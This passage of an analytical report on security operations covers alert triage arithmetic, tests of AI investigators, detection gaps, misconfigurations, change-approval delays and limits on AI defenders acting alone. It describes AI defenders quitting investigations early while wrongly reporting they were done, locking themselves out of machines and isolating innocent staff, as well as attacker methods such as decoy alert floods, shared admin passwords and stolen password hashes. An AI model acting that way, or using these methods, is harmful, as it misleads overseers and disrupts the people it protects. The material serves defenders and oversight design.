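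*SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes measuring that share under more normal conditions by inserting synthetic attacks into a SOC's feed and varying the number of irrelevant alerts around them. It predicted that fewer irrelevant alerts would help analysts identify an attack but would not affect how well they investigated it afterward.

### A worked example

Suppose five analysts each have 480 minutes a day and spend 20 minutes on an alert. Together they can examine 120 alerts a day. If 1,000 arrive each day, they can examine 12% of them.

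This estimate is fairly generous, because keeping five people on duty every day of the week takes at least seven employees, before allowing for holidays, and analysts have other work to do. If each investigation took 75 minutes, as in Prophet's survey, the team would get through only 32 alerts a day.

Now suppose that an attack raises k alerts, that the team opens each one with probability q, and that an analyst who opens one recognizes the attack with probability r. The chance of catching the attack is

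P = 1 − (1 − qr)^k.

With six alerts and random selection, the chance that an analyst opens at least one is 1 − 0.88^6, or 54%. If analysts recognize a real attack 70% of the time, close to the average in Layman and Roden's second group, the chance of catching it falls to 41%. If no sensor records the attack, k = 0 and staffing makes no difference.

The formula treats each judgment as independent, which makes the result optimistic. An analyst who decides that the first alert came from an administrator doing maintenance will probably think the same about the second. If everyone makes the same judgment about all six alerts, the chance of catching the attack is 54% times 70%, or 37%. The last two columns of the table show the chance with independent judgments and with a single shared judgment.

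| Situation | Chance of opening each attack alert | At least one opened | Caught, independent judgments | Caught, same judgment every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 12% | 54% | 41% | 37% |
| Good prioritization | 50% | 98% | 92% | 69% |
| Random selection, 4,000 extra alerts | 2.4% | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| Good prioritization, 480 convincing decoys | 10% | 47% | 35% | 33% |
| Every alert examined | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 70% |

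Real teams rank alerts by severity, the importance of the machine, and what they know of normal activity there, rather than choosing at random. The second row shows the result if ranking puts half of the attack's alerts among the 120 that the team opens. With the same five people, the chance of catching the attack rises from 41% to as much as 92%. The team now opens at least one of the attack's alerts almost every time, so catching the attack depends mainly on whether the analyst recognizes it.

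An attacker can worsen these figures by deliberately triggering harmless alerts. Guidetti and colleagues call this a prevalence denial attack, because it makes real attacks rarer in the queue and wears down the people reading it. The 4,000 extra alerts in the third row are about as many as the noisy AI attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* set off unintentionally in 32 minutes. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, argues that such noise will grow as AI makes attacks cheaper, and that teams built around human capacity will be among the first defenses to fail.

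A crude flood may backfire, though, because four thousand alerts from one machine in half an hour are a warning, and a team can treat them as a single incident. The decoys in the fourth row are a more serious problem. The attacker creates only 480, but they come from many accounts and score as high as the 120 alerts at the top of the queue, so the team can open only a fifth of the top group. This cancels the benefit of good prioritization with fewer extra alerts than a clumsy scan produces, but the attacker must know which alerts the ranking software scores highly.

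### What AI triage changes

In AI triage, a model investigates alerts and decides which ones a person should see. This can raise q a great deal, because a model can read every alert at any hour, but it raises r only if the model judges alerts better than the analyst does.

In the last row of the table, a model that examines all 1,000 alerts with the analysts' 70% accuracy catches almost every attack if its mistakes are independent, but only 70% of attacks if it makes the same mistake on every alert from an attack. A single model reading six alerts about the same stolen account is likely to repeat its mistakes, perhaps more than five tired analysts would.

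The model also has to dismiss harmless alerts reliably. If it wrongly escalates 10% of the 994 harmless ones, people get about 99 unnecessary cases a day, which take up most of the 120 cases they can examine. At 20% they get about 199, and the team again leaves some alerts unopened.

### Tests of AI investigators

The lowest scores come from Simbian, a vendor of AI software for SOCs, which published its own test in April 2026. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) describes how a model receives a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with recordings of real attack techniques mixed in, and has to search it and submit the exact times of the malicious events.

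The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 46%, the figure most news reports used. That score is an average over tactics, the categories of attacker behavior in a standard catalog called MITRE ATT&CK. The model's scores ranged from 63% in its best category to 25% for collection, in which an attacker gathers data to steal, according to Jacobs in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*. The same model found only 4.49% of individual events, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. None of the 11 models passed, which required finding at least half of the evidence in every category.

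Neither number measures the share of attacks that the model would catch, because one attack leaves many log records and a single correct find may be enough to start a response. The task is also harder than triage, because the model has no alert showing where to look. However, some models stopped early because they wrongly concluded that they had finished, an error that would matter in any SOC.

Simbian's explanation is that models need supporting software that supplies facts about the organization and keeps the investigation going. Its chief executive claimed in the company's announcement that it reaches 95% accuracy at customers this way. That is a sales claim, and accuracy is a poor measure here because, in the worked example, a program that dismissed every alert as harmless would be right 99.4% of the time.

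Models scored much higher in later tests with easier tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used a public training investigation with 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. Giving a cheaper model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, twice the budget to keep investigating raised its score by less than one point.

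But the questions specified what to look for, and 23 of the 31 came with context from earlier questions. The data has also been public since 2017. When Kassianik and colleagues removed access to the logs, some models could still answer a substantial share of the questions, presumably because the answers had been in their training data.

Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (November 2026) avoided that problem in *LEGION* by generating fresh data for each run. They work for Legion Security, so this is another vendor's test. The test hides 74 kinds of attack in the simulated activity of two companies, along with innocent events that resemble attacks, such as an employee logging in from abroad. Each investigation starts from one short alert. Across five ways of organizing them, the AI agents found 82% to 88% of the addresses and other traces that belonged to the attack, but 28% to 39% of the traces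 they reported were innocent.

Extra noise made little difference to one of the agents. When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the number of misleading innocent events, the share of traces it found fell from 88% to 87%, and the share of its reported traces that were correct fell from 69% to 67%. This suggests that a flood of innocent events would hurt an AI investigator less than a human team, at least once it has the right alert. But every investigation in the test began with an alert from a real attack, so the test doesn't show how often the agents would dismiss a harmless alert, or whether they would find the one real alert among 1,000.

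AI investigators also depend on alerts. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models disk copies from ten compromised machines, along with the alerts from each machine's security software. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts pointed to but struggled with intrusions that had triggered no alerts. No model found and repaired everything on any of the machines.

These tests differ so much that the rise from 4.49% to 93.9% in three months is weak evidence of progress. They also don't report how human analysts would do on the same material, so a SOC manager can't use them to judge whether the model is better than the analysts on the night shift. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) argues that useful tests need real telemetry and should fit each customer. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells security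 software and has a great deal of such telemetry, but the Simbian and Legion results suggest that the choice of data and task matters at least as much as the choice of model.

### AI in working teams, and what it costs

There is less evidence from working teams, and most of it concerns speed. In a survey by the vendor Prophet, 40% of respondents already used AI in their SOC, and they reported that it cut investigation time by about a third on average. In the worked example, that would reduce the time per alert from 20 minutes to a little over 13, so the team could examine 180 alerts a day instead of 120. With random selection and unchanged accuracy, the chance of catching the attack would rise from 41% to 55%, a smaller gain than good prioritization gives without any extra capacity.

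The survey's closest measure of accuracy is how often the AI's verdicts matched an experienced analyst's. Thirty percent of AI users reported a match at least 90% of the time, and another 44% reported 70% to 89%. High agreement is easy to reach when nearly every alert is harmless, and the analyst may also be wrong. A team that wants to know whether AI helps it catch attacks would have to measure agreement on real attacks separately.

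Fifty-seven percent of the AI users still require a person to review every verdict before closing the alert. If a review takes five minutes, five analysts can get through 480 a day, which is four times as many as before but still less than half of the queue. The reviews also have to be thorough. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow, and warns about analysts who accept confident, well-formatted answers without questioning them. The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study could struggle to check a model's reasoning, because they often reached the right verdict without knowing the right reason for it.

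The price of an AI investigation depends heavily on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 31 cents per attempt at a question, including paid lookups but not the log system or anyone's time to review the answers. In Simbian's test, one hunt by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $17.98 on average, while Gemini 3 Flash cost 19 cents and found about a third as many malicious events. For comparison, at an employer cost of $60 an hour, 20 minutes of an analyst's time costs $20.

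At 31 cents each, examining all 1,000 alerts would cost $310 a day, or more if some alerts raise several questions. At $17.98 each, it would cost about $18,000, nearly as much as paying people to do it. A team could run a cheap model on everything and save the expensive one for the alerts that look worst, but the team would then depend on the cheap model's ranking, which an attacker can try to mislead. Flooding the queue would still do damage, because an extra 4,000 alerts would add $1,240 to the day's bill at the lower price and about $72,000 at the higher one.

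## What defenders cannot see and what is set up wrong

Defenders who examine every alert can still miss an intruder who never sets one off. The machine may have no sensor, the logs may be gone, or the detection rules may not cover what the intruder is doing. Many networks also contain misconfigurations, which are settings, permissions or missing controls that leave a system open to attack even if its software has no flaw. Both problems often occur because organizations don't fully know their own networks. If a server has been forgotten, nobody will install a sensor on it or change its factory password.

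### Missing sensors and missing logs

Unmanaged devices, which the IT department doesn't control and may not know about, are hard to count because they are missing from device inventories. The closest figure comes from Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 incidents that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Investigators found unprotected systems in 29% of them. That figure counts a company with one unprotected server among 2,000 machines the same as a company with no protection at all, so an exercise designer can't use it to decide how many machines should lack a sensor. All of these organizations also had a serious security problem, so they may be less well protected than average.

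Most of Sophos's cases involved organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees, but large companies have similar gaps. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026*, based on more than 750 incidents, describes companies with endpoint protection on every machine in one business unit and little or none in another. It lists mergers among the causes, as with the hospital group's two clinics.

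Missing logs were even more common than unprotected systems in Sophos's cases. The number of cases in which logs had expired doubled in a year, mostly because of firewalls that keep logs for only seven days by default, and sometimes only 24 hours. Intruders had been inside for a median of three days before anyone noticed, by which time a firewall that keeps logs for 24 hours has deleted the record of the break-in. In 42% of cases, investigators could tell that the attacker had used stolen login details but not how the attacker got them.

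Government specialists have the same difficulty. In July 2025, CISA and the US Coast Guard (CISA and USCG, 2025) reported on a search for intruders at a critical infrastructure organization that had invited them in. They found no sign of an intruder, but they couldn't look for everything they had planned to because workstations weren't sending their logs to the central system, the logs left out important details of the commands people ran, and older records were gone. The organization also had no record of what normal activity looked like, so it lacked one of the main advantages defenders are supposed to have on their own network.

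### Rules that never raise an alert

Many SOCs collect their logs in a SIEM (security information and event management system), which searches them using detection rules. CardinalOps, which sells tools for managing those rules, examined hundreds of working SIEMs with more than 13,000 rules in total. The logs contained enough information to detect over 90% of the techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalog, according to BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025). But the rules covered only 21% of the techniques, and only four of the ten that attackers use most, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*.

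The 21% figure counts rare and common techniques equally and leaves out alerts from other tools, such as endpoint detection. It may be more worrying that 13% of the rules could never raise an alert, for example because the logs lacked a field that the rule checks. A practitioner with almost 20 years' experience, writing for SANS, describes a similar search that could never have worked, although the data was arriving and the tool was running. The team has no obvious way to notice a broken rule, because a working rule also raises no alerts when there is nothing to detect.

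Picus, another vendor, tests detection by running harmless simulated attacks on its customers' live networks. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports the results of 338 million simulated attacks run in the first half of 2026. The customers' systems logged 58% of the attacks but raised an alert for only 14%. Other controls stopped 69% of the attacks, and a missing alert matters less when the attack has already been stopped. But controls stopped only about 10% of attempts to look around the network and collect data, which are quiet steps an intruder has to take.

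The 14% is a rate per simulated attack, and a real intrusion has many steps. If an intrusion has ten steps and each has an independent 14% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.86^10, or 78%. But the intrusion raises only 1.4 alerts on average, compared with six in the earlier example of five analysts with 1,000 alerts a day. This lowers the team's chance of catching the attack from 41% to 11% if analysts pick alerts at random, and from 92% to 40% if they prioritize well. Real gaps in detection also cluster, and an attacker who uses only machines without sensors raises no alerts.

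### Common faults and what the percentages count

The best-known list of misconfigurations comes from the US National Security Agency and CISA (NSA and CISA, 2023). Both agencies have teams that break into networks with the owners' permission, review settings and investigate real attacks. CISA's assessment teams alone had by then examined more than 1,000 separate parts of networks.

| Fault on the list | In plain terms |
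|---|---|
| Default configurations | Factory passwords and unsafe factory settings |
| Improper separation of user and administrator privilege | Everyday accounts with administrator powers |
| Insufficient internal network monitoring | Too few sensors inside the network |
| Lack of network segmentation | No barriers between parts of the network |
| Poor patch management | Late or missing updates |
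| Bypass of system access controls | Logins that accept a stolen password hash |
| Weak or misconfigured multifactor authentication | A second login check that attackers can get around |
| Insufficient access control on shared folders and services | Files open to people who don't need them |
| Poor credential hygiene | Guessable passwords, or readable ones in files |
| Unrestricted code execution | Computers that run any program |

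The order is not a ranking, and the advisory doesn't give frequencies. It uses "misconfiguration" broadly, to include unpatched software and poor monitoring.

CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) does give frequencies, for tests in the 12 months to September 2023. Valid accounts, meaning real login details, were the most successful way in, at 41%, followed by emailed links at 26%. The document describes these percentages as success rates across 145 assessments, but they are almost certainly shares of all the successes at that stage of an attack, because the percentages for each stage add up to about 100. The share of organizations with an exploitable account could therefore be higher or lower than 41%. The number of assessments is also slightly uncertain, because CISA's announcement (2024) gives it as 143.

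Newer figures also measure different things. Those in the table come from Sophos, Palo Alto Networks and Verizon's 2026 report. Some of Verizon's password figures come from SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* and SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*. Multifactor authentication (MFA) asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Active Directory is the central account system on most Windows networks.

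| Finding | Rate | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA missing or misconfigured | 59% | Incidents | Sophos |
| More permissions than needed | 99% | Cloud users, roles and services | Palo Alto Networks |
| Missing or weak cloud MFA fully fixed | 23% | Outside suppliers | Verizon |
| Password already exposed in a leak | 4% | Active Directory accounts | SecurityInfoWatch |
| Password reused | 6% | Active Directory accounts | SpyCloud |
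| Password too simple | Under 1% | Active Directory accounts | SecurityInfoWatch |

A low rate per account can still mean that nearly every organization has the fault. If 4% of passwords have leaked, a company with 100 accounts has a 98% chance of having at least one leaked password, assuming the accounts are independent. The 99% figure, by contrast, can overstate the risk. It counts any identity with even one unneeded permission, however harmless, so it is a poor guide to how many of the 680,000 identities an attacker could use to do damage.

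Some of the victims Sophos reported on believed MFA was on when it wasn't. An exercise based on those organizations' descriptions of their own security would give the defender a control that doesn't exist.

### How one fault defeats several controls

At the organization that CISA and the Coast Guard searched, scripts had created the same administrator accounts on many workstations, with identical passwords that never expired. The scripts contained the passwords in plain text. With permission, the team used one to log in to a workstation, then opened a remote desktop connection to a second. Anyone who found that script could have controlled every workstation that had the account.

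A shared password like this can make network separation useless. Barriers between departments usually have to let administrators through, and the attacker now logs in as one. The login is also harder to detect because it looks like maintenance, and this organization's workstation login records never reached the SIEM. Isolating one machine doesn't remove the attacker, since the same password works on the next one.

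The fault affected workstations but not servers, so the password alone didn't give access to the entire network. A separate fault made it more dangerous by letting a standard user connect from an ordinary office workstation to the network that controlled industrial equipment. CISA and USCG showed that this connection was possible but didn't show that an attacker could have taken over the equipment.

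Testing each control separately can understate an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker must pass three barriers and has an independent 10% chance of passing each, the chance of passing all three is 0.1%. If the attacker also has a 5% chance of finding a password that opens all three, the total rises to about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as high.

Attackers can take a similar shortcut through office printers. Many still have factory passwords, and some store the login details of a powerful network account so that staff can save scans to a shared drive. An attacker who logs in to the printer can take those details and use them elsewhere. NSA and CISA also describe networks that require a smart card to log in but keep an old password hash for each account. If the hash never changes, an attacker who steals it can get in without the card for as long as the account exists.

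### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes how AISI used frontier models to look for such faults in its own systems. The search lasted two weeks and used a staging copy of AISI's research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy had the same defenses as the real platform but no real data. The models played an attacker who had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or steal login details.

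Staff tried three methods. They had a coding agent read the platform's source code and report problems. They ran an autonomous agent in the staging copy to try to read things a researcher shouldn't. A security researcher also directed a model, approving each action before it ran and following up the best leads.

The autonomous agent and the researcher-led search both found a fault in how the platform kept users apart. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. AISI also says that a misconfiguration let attackers impersonate other users, apparently the same fault. One model found the chain for under £150 in usage fees, and fees for the entire project were under £1,000. Engineers have since fixed the fault, which they thought a routine review would probably have missed.

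Having the model read the source code took the least effort to set up but the most staff time overall. It produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical", but an engineer who knew the code found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had said or impossible to exploit. Some were trade-offs the team had made on purpose, and others were already prevented by another part of the code. Sorting the reports required the most experienced engineers. AISI reports the model fees but not the engineers' hours, so the full cost per fault is unknown.

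The search was also an unplanned test of AISI's own sensors. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of the more aggressive behavior, such as repeated attempts to take on other credentials. An organization with only the basic system would have had monitoring in place but received no alerts about the agent.

AISI has more AI and security expertise than most organizations. Its platform is also defined largely in code, which a model can read from start to finish. A hospital network that has grown for 20 years and absorbed two clinics probably has no comparable description in code.

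### Whether AI can remove faults faster than they appear

Unlike patching, correcting a setting doesn't require waiting for a vendor, so AI might save more time here. But new faults keep appearing, and in the long run the average number open equals the number created per month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open.

Verizon found that suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and permission faults in their cloud accounts, and up to a month to fix half of the MFA faults. If faults close at a constant rate, a half-life of eight months means the average fault stays open for about 11.5 months. A company that creates ten a month then has about 115 open. Cutting the half-life to one month would leave about 14, or about 43 if the company also created faults three times as fast.

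These half-lives cover only faults that somebody has found. Nobody had identified AISI's five-step chain before, so the clearest benefit of AI so far is finding faults like it. Fixing them still takes somebody who knows what depends on the setting. For example, removing a permission that nobody has used for 60 days can look safe but stop the annual accounts from running.

Organizations are also creating faults in new ways. Verizon reports that the share of employees who regularly use AI on work devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year, and that two thirds of users reach AI services through accounts their employer doesn't manage. Palo Alto Networks reports that after attackers broke into one company's customer database through a connected sales tool, the company found nearly 100 other outside services with access to the same database. Many were dormant, unmonitored or owned by people who had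 left.

The trend over the past few years is mixed. In Picus's tests, the share of simulated attacks that controls prevented fell from 69% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, then returned to 69% in 2026. The share that raised an alert rose from 12% to 14% in 2025 and stayed there in 2026. Sophos found MFA missing or misconfigured in 59% of cases, down from 64% a year earlier. Picus's testers took over the main administrator account in 19% of tests in 2025, down from 24%, according to Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*. This is slow progress at best, though nearly all the data predates the strongest current models. An organization could run a search as cheap as AISI's every month if it had enough experienced engineers to check the results.

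### A complete map, working sensors and every password

An exercise that gives the defender a complete map leaves out the problem of forgotten servers, but real maps can also be wrong about the machines they include. NSA and CISA report that their teams often got into industrial networks that the owners had assured them were not connected to the office network. The teams found special-purpose, forgotten or accidental links. A defender who trusts a map without these links won't watch the route the attacker takes, and may rule it out when investigating.

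When an exercise guarantees that every sensor works, the defender can assume that no alerts means no attack. In a real SOC, a server may produce no alerts because nothing is happening, the sensor has stopped or the detection rule is broken. One large organization with mature security failed to notice CISA's testers even when they deliberately made their activity conspicuous to provoke a response. An exercise in which every sensor works can't test whether a defender, human or AI, would think to check why there are no alerts.

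A defender who is given administrator passwords for every host won't face the problem of an old billing server that nobody can log in to. Supplying the passwords can also hide how the range is set up. If the organizers used one password everywhere for convenience, they have built in the fault that CISA and the Coast Guard found, and an attacker that discovers it will look more skilled than it is. If every password is unique and strong, the range leaves out one of the easiest ways to move through a real network. Organizers can also add faults by accident, as AISI did with the router in Zero Energy.

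## How long permission to act takes

A defender who has spotted the intrusion and has the right passwords may still need permission to act. Installing a fix on a working system usually needs approval from the people who manage changes. Isolating a machine during an attack needs approval from someone with the authority to accept the outage. Some steps also need clearance from a supplier, a regulator or an outside lawyer. These waits can last from minutes to weeks, so an exercise shouldn't use the same delay for all of them.

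### Approval to change a working system

In the hospital example, an engineer who wants to patch the gateway submits a request that describes the patch, its risks and how to undo it. If the change is risky, the request goes to a change advisory board, a group of technical and business managers who assess, authorize and schedule changes. Once the board approves it, the engineer waits for a maintenance window, an agreed period when an outage does the least harm. A request that just misses a Wednesday meeting waits a week for the next one and then until Sunday for the window, so a 20-minute installation happens 11 days later.

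An emergency change follows a faster version of the procedure, often with one senior person approving it by phone. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives a security patch as an example of an emergency change. Each firm has to decide whether the gateway patch qualifies, and firms differ widely in what they treat as an emergency. Emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of changes overall in the FCA's sample, but almost 20% at some firms.

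DORA, a long-running research program on software delivery, has studied whether these boards help. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, approval by people outside the team slows delivery, and the researchers found no evidence that it reduces the share of changes that fail. They explain that slow approval leads teams to release changes in large batches, which are more likely to go wrong. They recommend having a colleague review each change, backed by automatic tests, and making the normal process fast enough for emergencies. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes an earlier conclusion from the same program, in the 2018 book *Accelerate*, that organizations with external approval also took longer to restore service after a failure.

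These are correlations, and an organization with fragile systems may have set up a strict board because those systems kept failing, which would hide any benefit of the board. They also show the direction of the relationship but not the delay in days. DORA advises organizations to time their own approval waits, and an exercise designer would have to do the same.

The FCA's review covers more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected nothing all year. The boards might approve without much thought, or engineers might submit only well-prepared requests. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes, but they are larger and harder to test.

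Emergency changes caused new incidents only 1.5% of the time, despite faster approval. The FCA notes that staff may not have logged a new incident when one was already open, so the true rate may be higher.

### Authority to cut off an intruder

Containment is a different decision because someone has to accept an outage now on incomplete evidence. Datta's *From Tabletop to Reality* describes crisis exercises for executives in which organizations lose time because nobody is sure who can declare a crisis and leaders hesitate until they know more. Datta considers slow decisions the main limit and says detection rarely is. This is a practitioner's observation without counts or times, and it comes from exercises in which somebody announces the attack, so participants don't have to detect it. During CISA's test, the SOC noticed nothing and therefore never had to decide on containment.

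The best recent breakdown of real containment times comes from industrial sites. Christopher (2025) surveyed 330 people for the SANS Institute's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, and 22% of them (about 73) reported an incident in the past year. The times run from detection to containment.

| Time to contain | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 25% |
| 6 to 24 hours | 40% |
| 2 to 7 days | 13% |
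| 8 to 30 days | 5% |
| 1 to 12 months | 10% |
| Unknown | 8% |

Organizations in the 2026 edition of IBM's yearly breach study took much longer, a mean of 64 days to contain a breach after 183 days to identify it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The study covered 602 organizations, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

Part of the difference is that the 64-day figure is a mean, which a few slow cases can raise. Christopher's survey has a mean of about 16 days if each range is counted at its midpoint, although most incidents ended within 24 hours. The slowest tenth, about seven incidents, accounts for nearly 90% of that mean. An exercise designer who treated 64 days as typical would make most defenders far too slow.

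Neither source separates the wait for permission from the technical work, so their totals already include the approval delay, and an exercise that uses them shouldn't add it again. Better data may not be available soon, because few teams seem to report even the total time. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) found that the number of incidents handled was the most commonly reported SOC metric for the tenth year in a row, and recommended time from detection to containment as a better one.

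The closest thing to a timed comparison of containment decisions is a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026). It ran 73 attacks against an artificial company of 200 people and compared a policy in which a person reviews every alert with one in which an AI model can act alone. Under the second policy, the model isolated a machine or account when it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts it classified as harmless, and passed the rest to a person.

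| Measure | Person reviews every alert | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Canale drew the review delays from an assumed distribution, so the 28.7 minutes isn't a measurement of real people. The medians also cover different sets of attacks. But the fall from 32 to 17 is useful, because it probably has little to do with the model's power to isolate machines. In a related test on the same attacks, the model wrongly closed every alert as harmless for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected. An organization could let an AI isolate machines without letting it dismiss alerts.

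### Clearance from outside

The hospital may not be free to act alone even when its own managers agree. If a supplier runs the gateway, the supplier's staff have to make the change. A lawyer may want investigators to copy a disk before anyone wipes it, and an insurer may want its own forensics firm to do the copying. Crowley advises every organization to be ready to bring in outside lawyers, insurers, forensics specialists and communications staff when an incident grows.

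There seem to be no published timings for these waits for permission. The waits probably delay rebuilding and public statements more than the first isolation of a machine, unless an outside company controls that machine. Organizations mostly have to notify regulators of an incident by a deadline rather than get their approval for the response. Datta reports that organizations often involve legal staff only after the technical escalation and then miss those deadlines.

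Suppliers also make changes without asking. Most firms in the FCA's review did not effectively track changes by third parties, and in 2019 such changes caused 22% of the third-party incidents that firms reported to the regulator.

### The case for approval

Changes caused only 7.4% of the customer-facing incidents in the FCA's sample, but 24% of those that firms rated as high severity. Managers therefore have good reason to hesitate before letting someone alter a live system.

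The best-known example is CrowdStrike's faulty security software update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A hospital's change board couldn't have prevented the crashes, because the update went directly from CrowdStrike to the machines. Releasing it to a small group of machines first probably would have prevented them, so the case supports testing and gradual release more than approval by committee.

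AI defenders have made similar mistakes on a smaller scale. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, some locked themselves out of machines they were protecting. In Canale's simulation, the automatic policy took 16 actions a day, two of which disrupted innocent activity, for example by isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Raising the required confidence from 80% to 95% reduced the wrongful actions only to 1.3 out of 14 a day. Staff at a company of 200 people would notice even one wrongful action a day.

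Whether to wait depends on the machine. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, L the damage prevented by acting now instead of after approval, and C the cost of cutting off the machine wrongly. If the manager would eventually make the right decision, acting at once is worthwhile when

p > C / (C + L).

If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 and acting early against a real attack saves $50,000, the analyst should isolate the laptop whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.4%. If a wrongful outage on a medication server costs $100,000 and early action saves $300,000, the threshold is 25%. If the outage costs ten times what early action saves, the threshold rises to 91%, slightly above the 88% of automatic actions that were right in Canale's simulation. A hospital can therefore reasonably let the night shift isolate any laptop but no medication server.

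### What AI agents may do alone

Most organizations still require a person to approve an AI's actions. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 14% of security professionals said AI could act independently in their SOC, including some steps to fix problems. Another 70% let it act with human approval, and 13% let it only make recommendations. Among heads of security, 18% said their AI could act alone, but only 9% of threat analysts did, and analysts are more likely to know which actions the software can take. Darktrace sells defensive AI, so it has no obvious interest in understating how many organizations let AI act alone.

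*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found a similar result with a different question. Only 7% of organizations using AI for security called their deployment fully autonomous. When asked which decisions they trusted AI to make without human involvement, 37% of respondents chose incident response, but only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. This is odd, because a sensible response depends on knowing that the threat is real. About two thirds said AI had misled them at least once in the past year.

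Governments seem at least as cautious. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) looked for defensive AI that governments had publicly disclosed using, and in every system it found, an analyst kept authority over each action. Secret systems may have more freedom to act without an analyst's approval.

The surveys don't break autonomy down by action, so the detail comes mainly from proposals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests an "action envelope", a list of actions that an accountable person approves in advance. The AI can take these immediately, and staff review them afterward. Any other action requires approval or is unavailable to the AI. The list might include slowing down a burst of login attempts and isolating a machine that is sending out stolen data. To qualify, an action must mainly be one the organization can reverse soon enough to tolerate a mistake.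 Unblocking a web address takes seconds. Reconnecting a medication server may be just as quick, but a patient could already have missed a dose, which reconnecting it can't reverse.

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts a similar idea from the rules for self-driving cars, which define the conditions in which a car may drive itself. Its AI defender may act alone only within set limits, and only if people can interrupt it, undo its actions and reconstruct what it did from the logs. A defender that locks itself out of a machine fails part of this test, because it can no longer undo its own change.

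Few organizations have much guidance. The first joint guidance on AI agents from the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies appeared only in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* is a simple table with one row for each security task, showing what the AI may do and who is accountable. An exercise could use such a table directly as its rules for an AI defender.

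### When requests outnumber approvers

An AI that must ask before every action can produce requests faster than people can consider them. Suppose one duty manager takes ten minutes per decision on average, so can make six an hour. In the simplest queueing model, with requests arriving at random and decisions varying in length, the average wait before the manager looks at a request is

W = λ / (μ(μ − λ)),

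where λ is the number of requests per hour and μ is the number the manager can handle. With three requests an hour, the wait is 10 minutes. With five, it is 50 minutes, although the manager still has some free time. With seven, the queue grows for as long as the requests keep coming.

A manager who has to approve every action at machine speed will probably start approving requests without reading them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls this kind of approval "theatre" and predicts that organizations would drop the requirement in practice. Approving some actions in advance leaves the manager time to review the others. An exercise in which the approver always answers the AI defender in five minutes doesn't model this overload, particularly if several agents are sending requests at once.

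An approved action can still fail because of a firewall error, so *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) recommends recording the decision separately from the technical result. An exercise log should do the same so that reviewers don't blame the manager for the firewall error.

### A containment timeline

Suppose a sensor detects an attack at minute 5. Triage takes 15 minutes, so the analyst asks for permission to act at minute 20. Approval takes 30 minutes and carrying out the action takes five, so the defenders contain the attack at minute 55. An attacker who takes the first target at minute 22 has 33 more minutes to work.

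Without the approval step, containment happens at minute 25, which is still too late to save the first target, because triage and execution take 20 minutes and the defender has only 17 between detection and the loss of that target. Faster approval still limits the damage. The table assumes that the attacker takes another machine every ten minutes after the first and that containment stops the attack completely.

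| Response | Triage | Approval | Contained at minute | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step after another | 15 min | 30 min | 55 | 4 |
| Analyst calls the manager when triage starts | 15 min | 30 min, at the same time | 40 | 2 |
| AI triage, then a person approves | 1 min | 30 min | 41 | 2 |
| Analyst acts on authority given in advance | 15 min | None | 25 | 1 |
| AI triage and authority given in advance | 1 min | None | 11 | 0 |
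| Manager takes three hours to decide | 15 min | 180 min | 205 | 19 |

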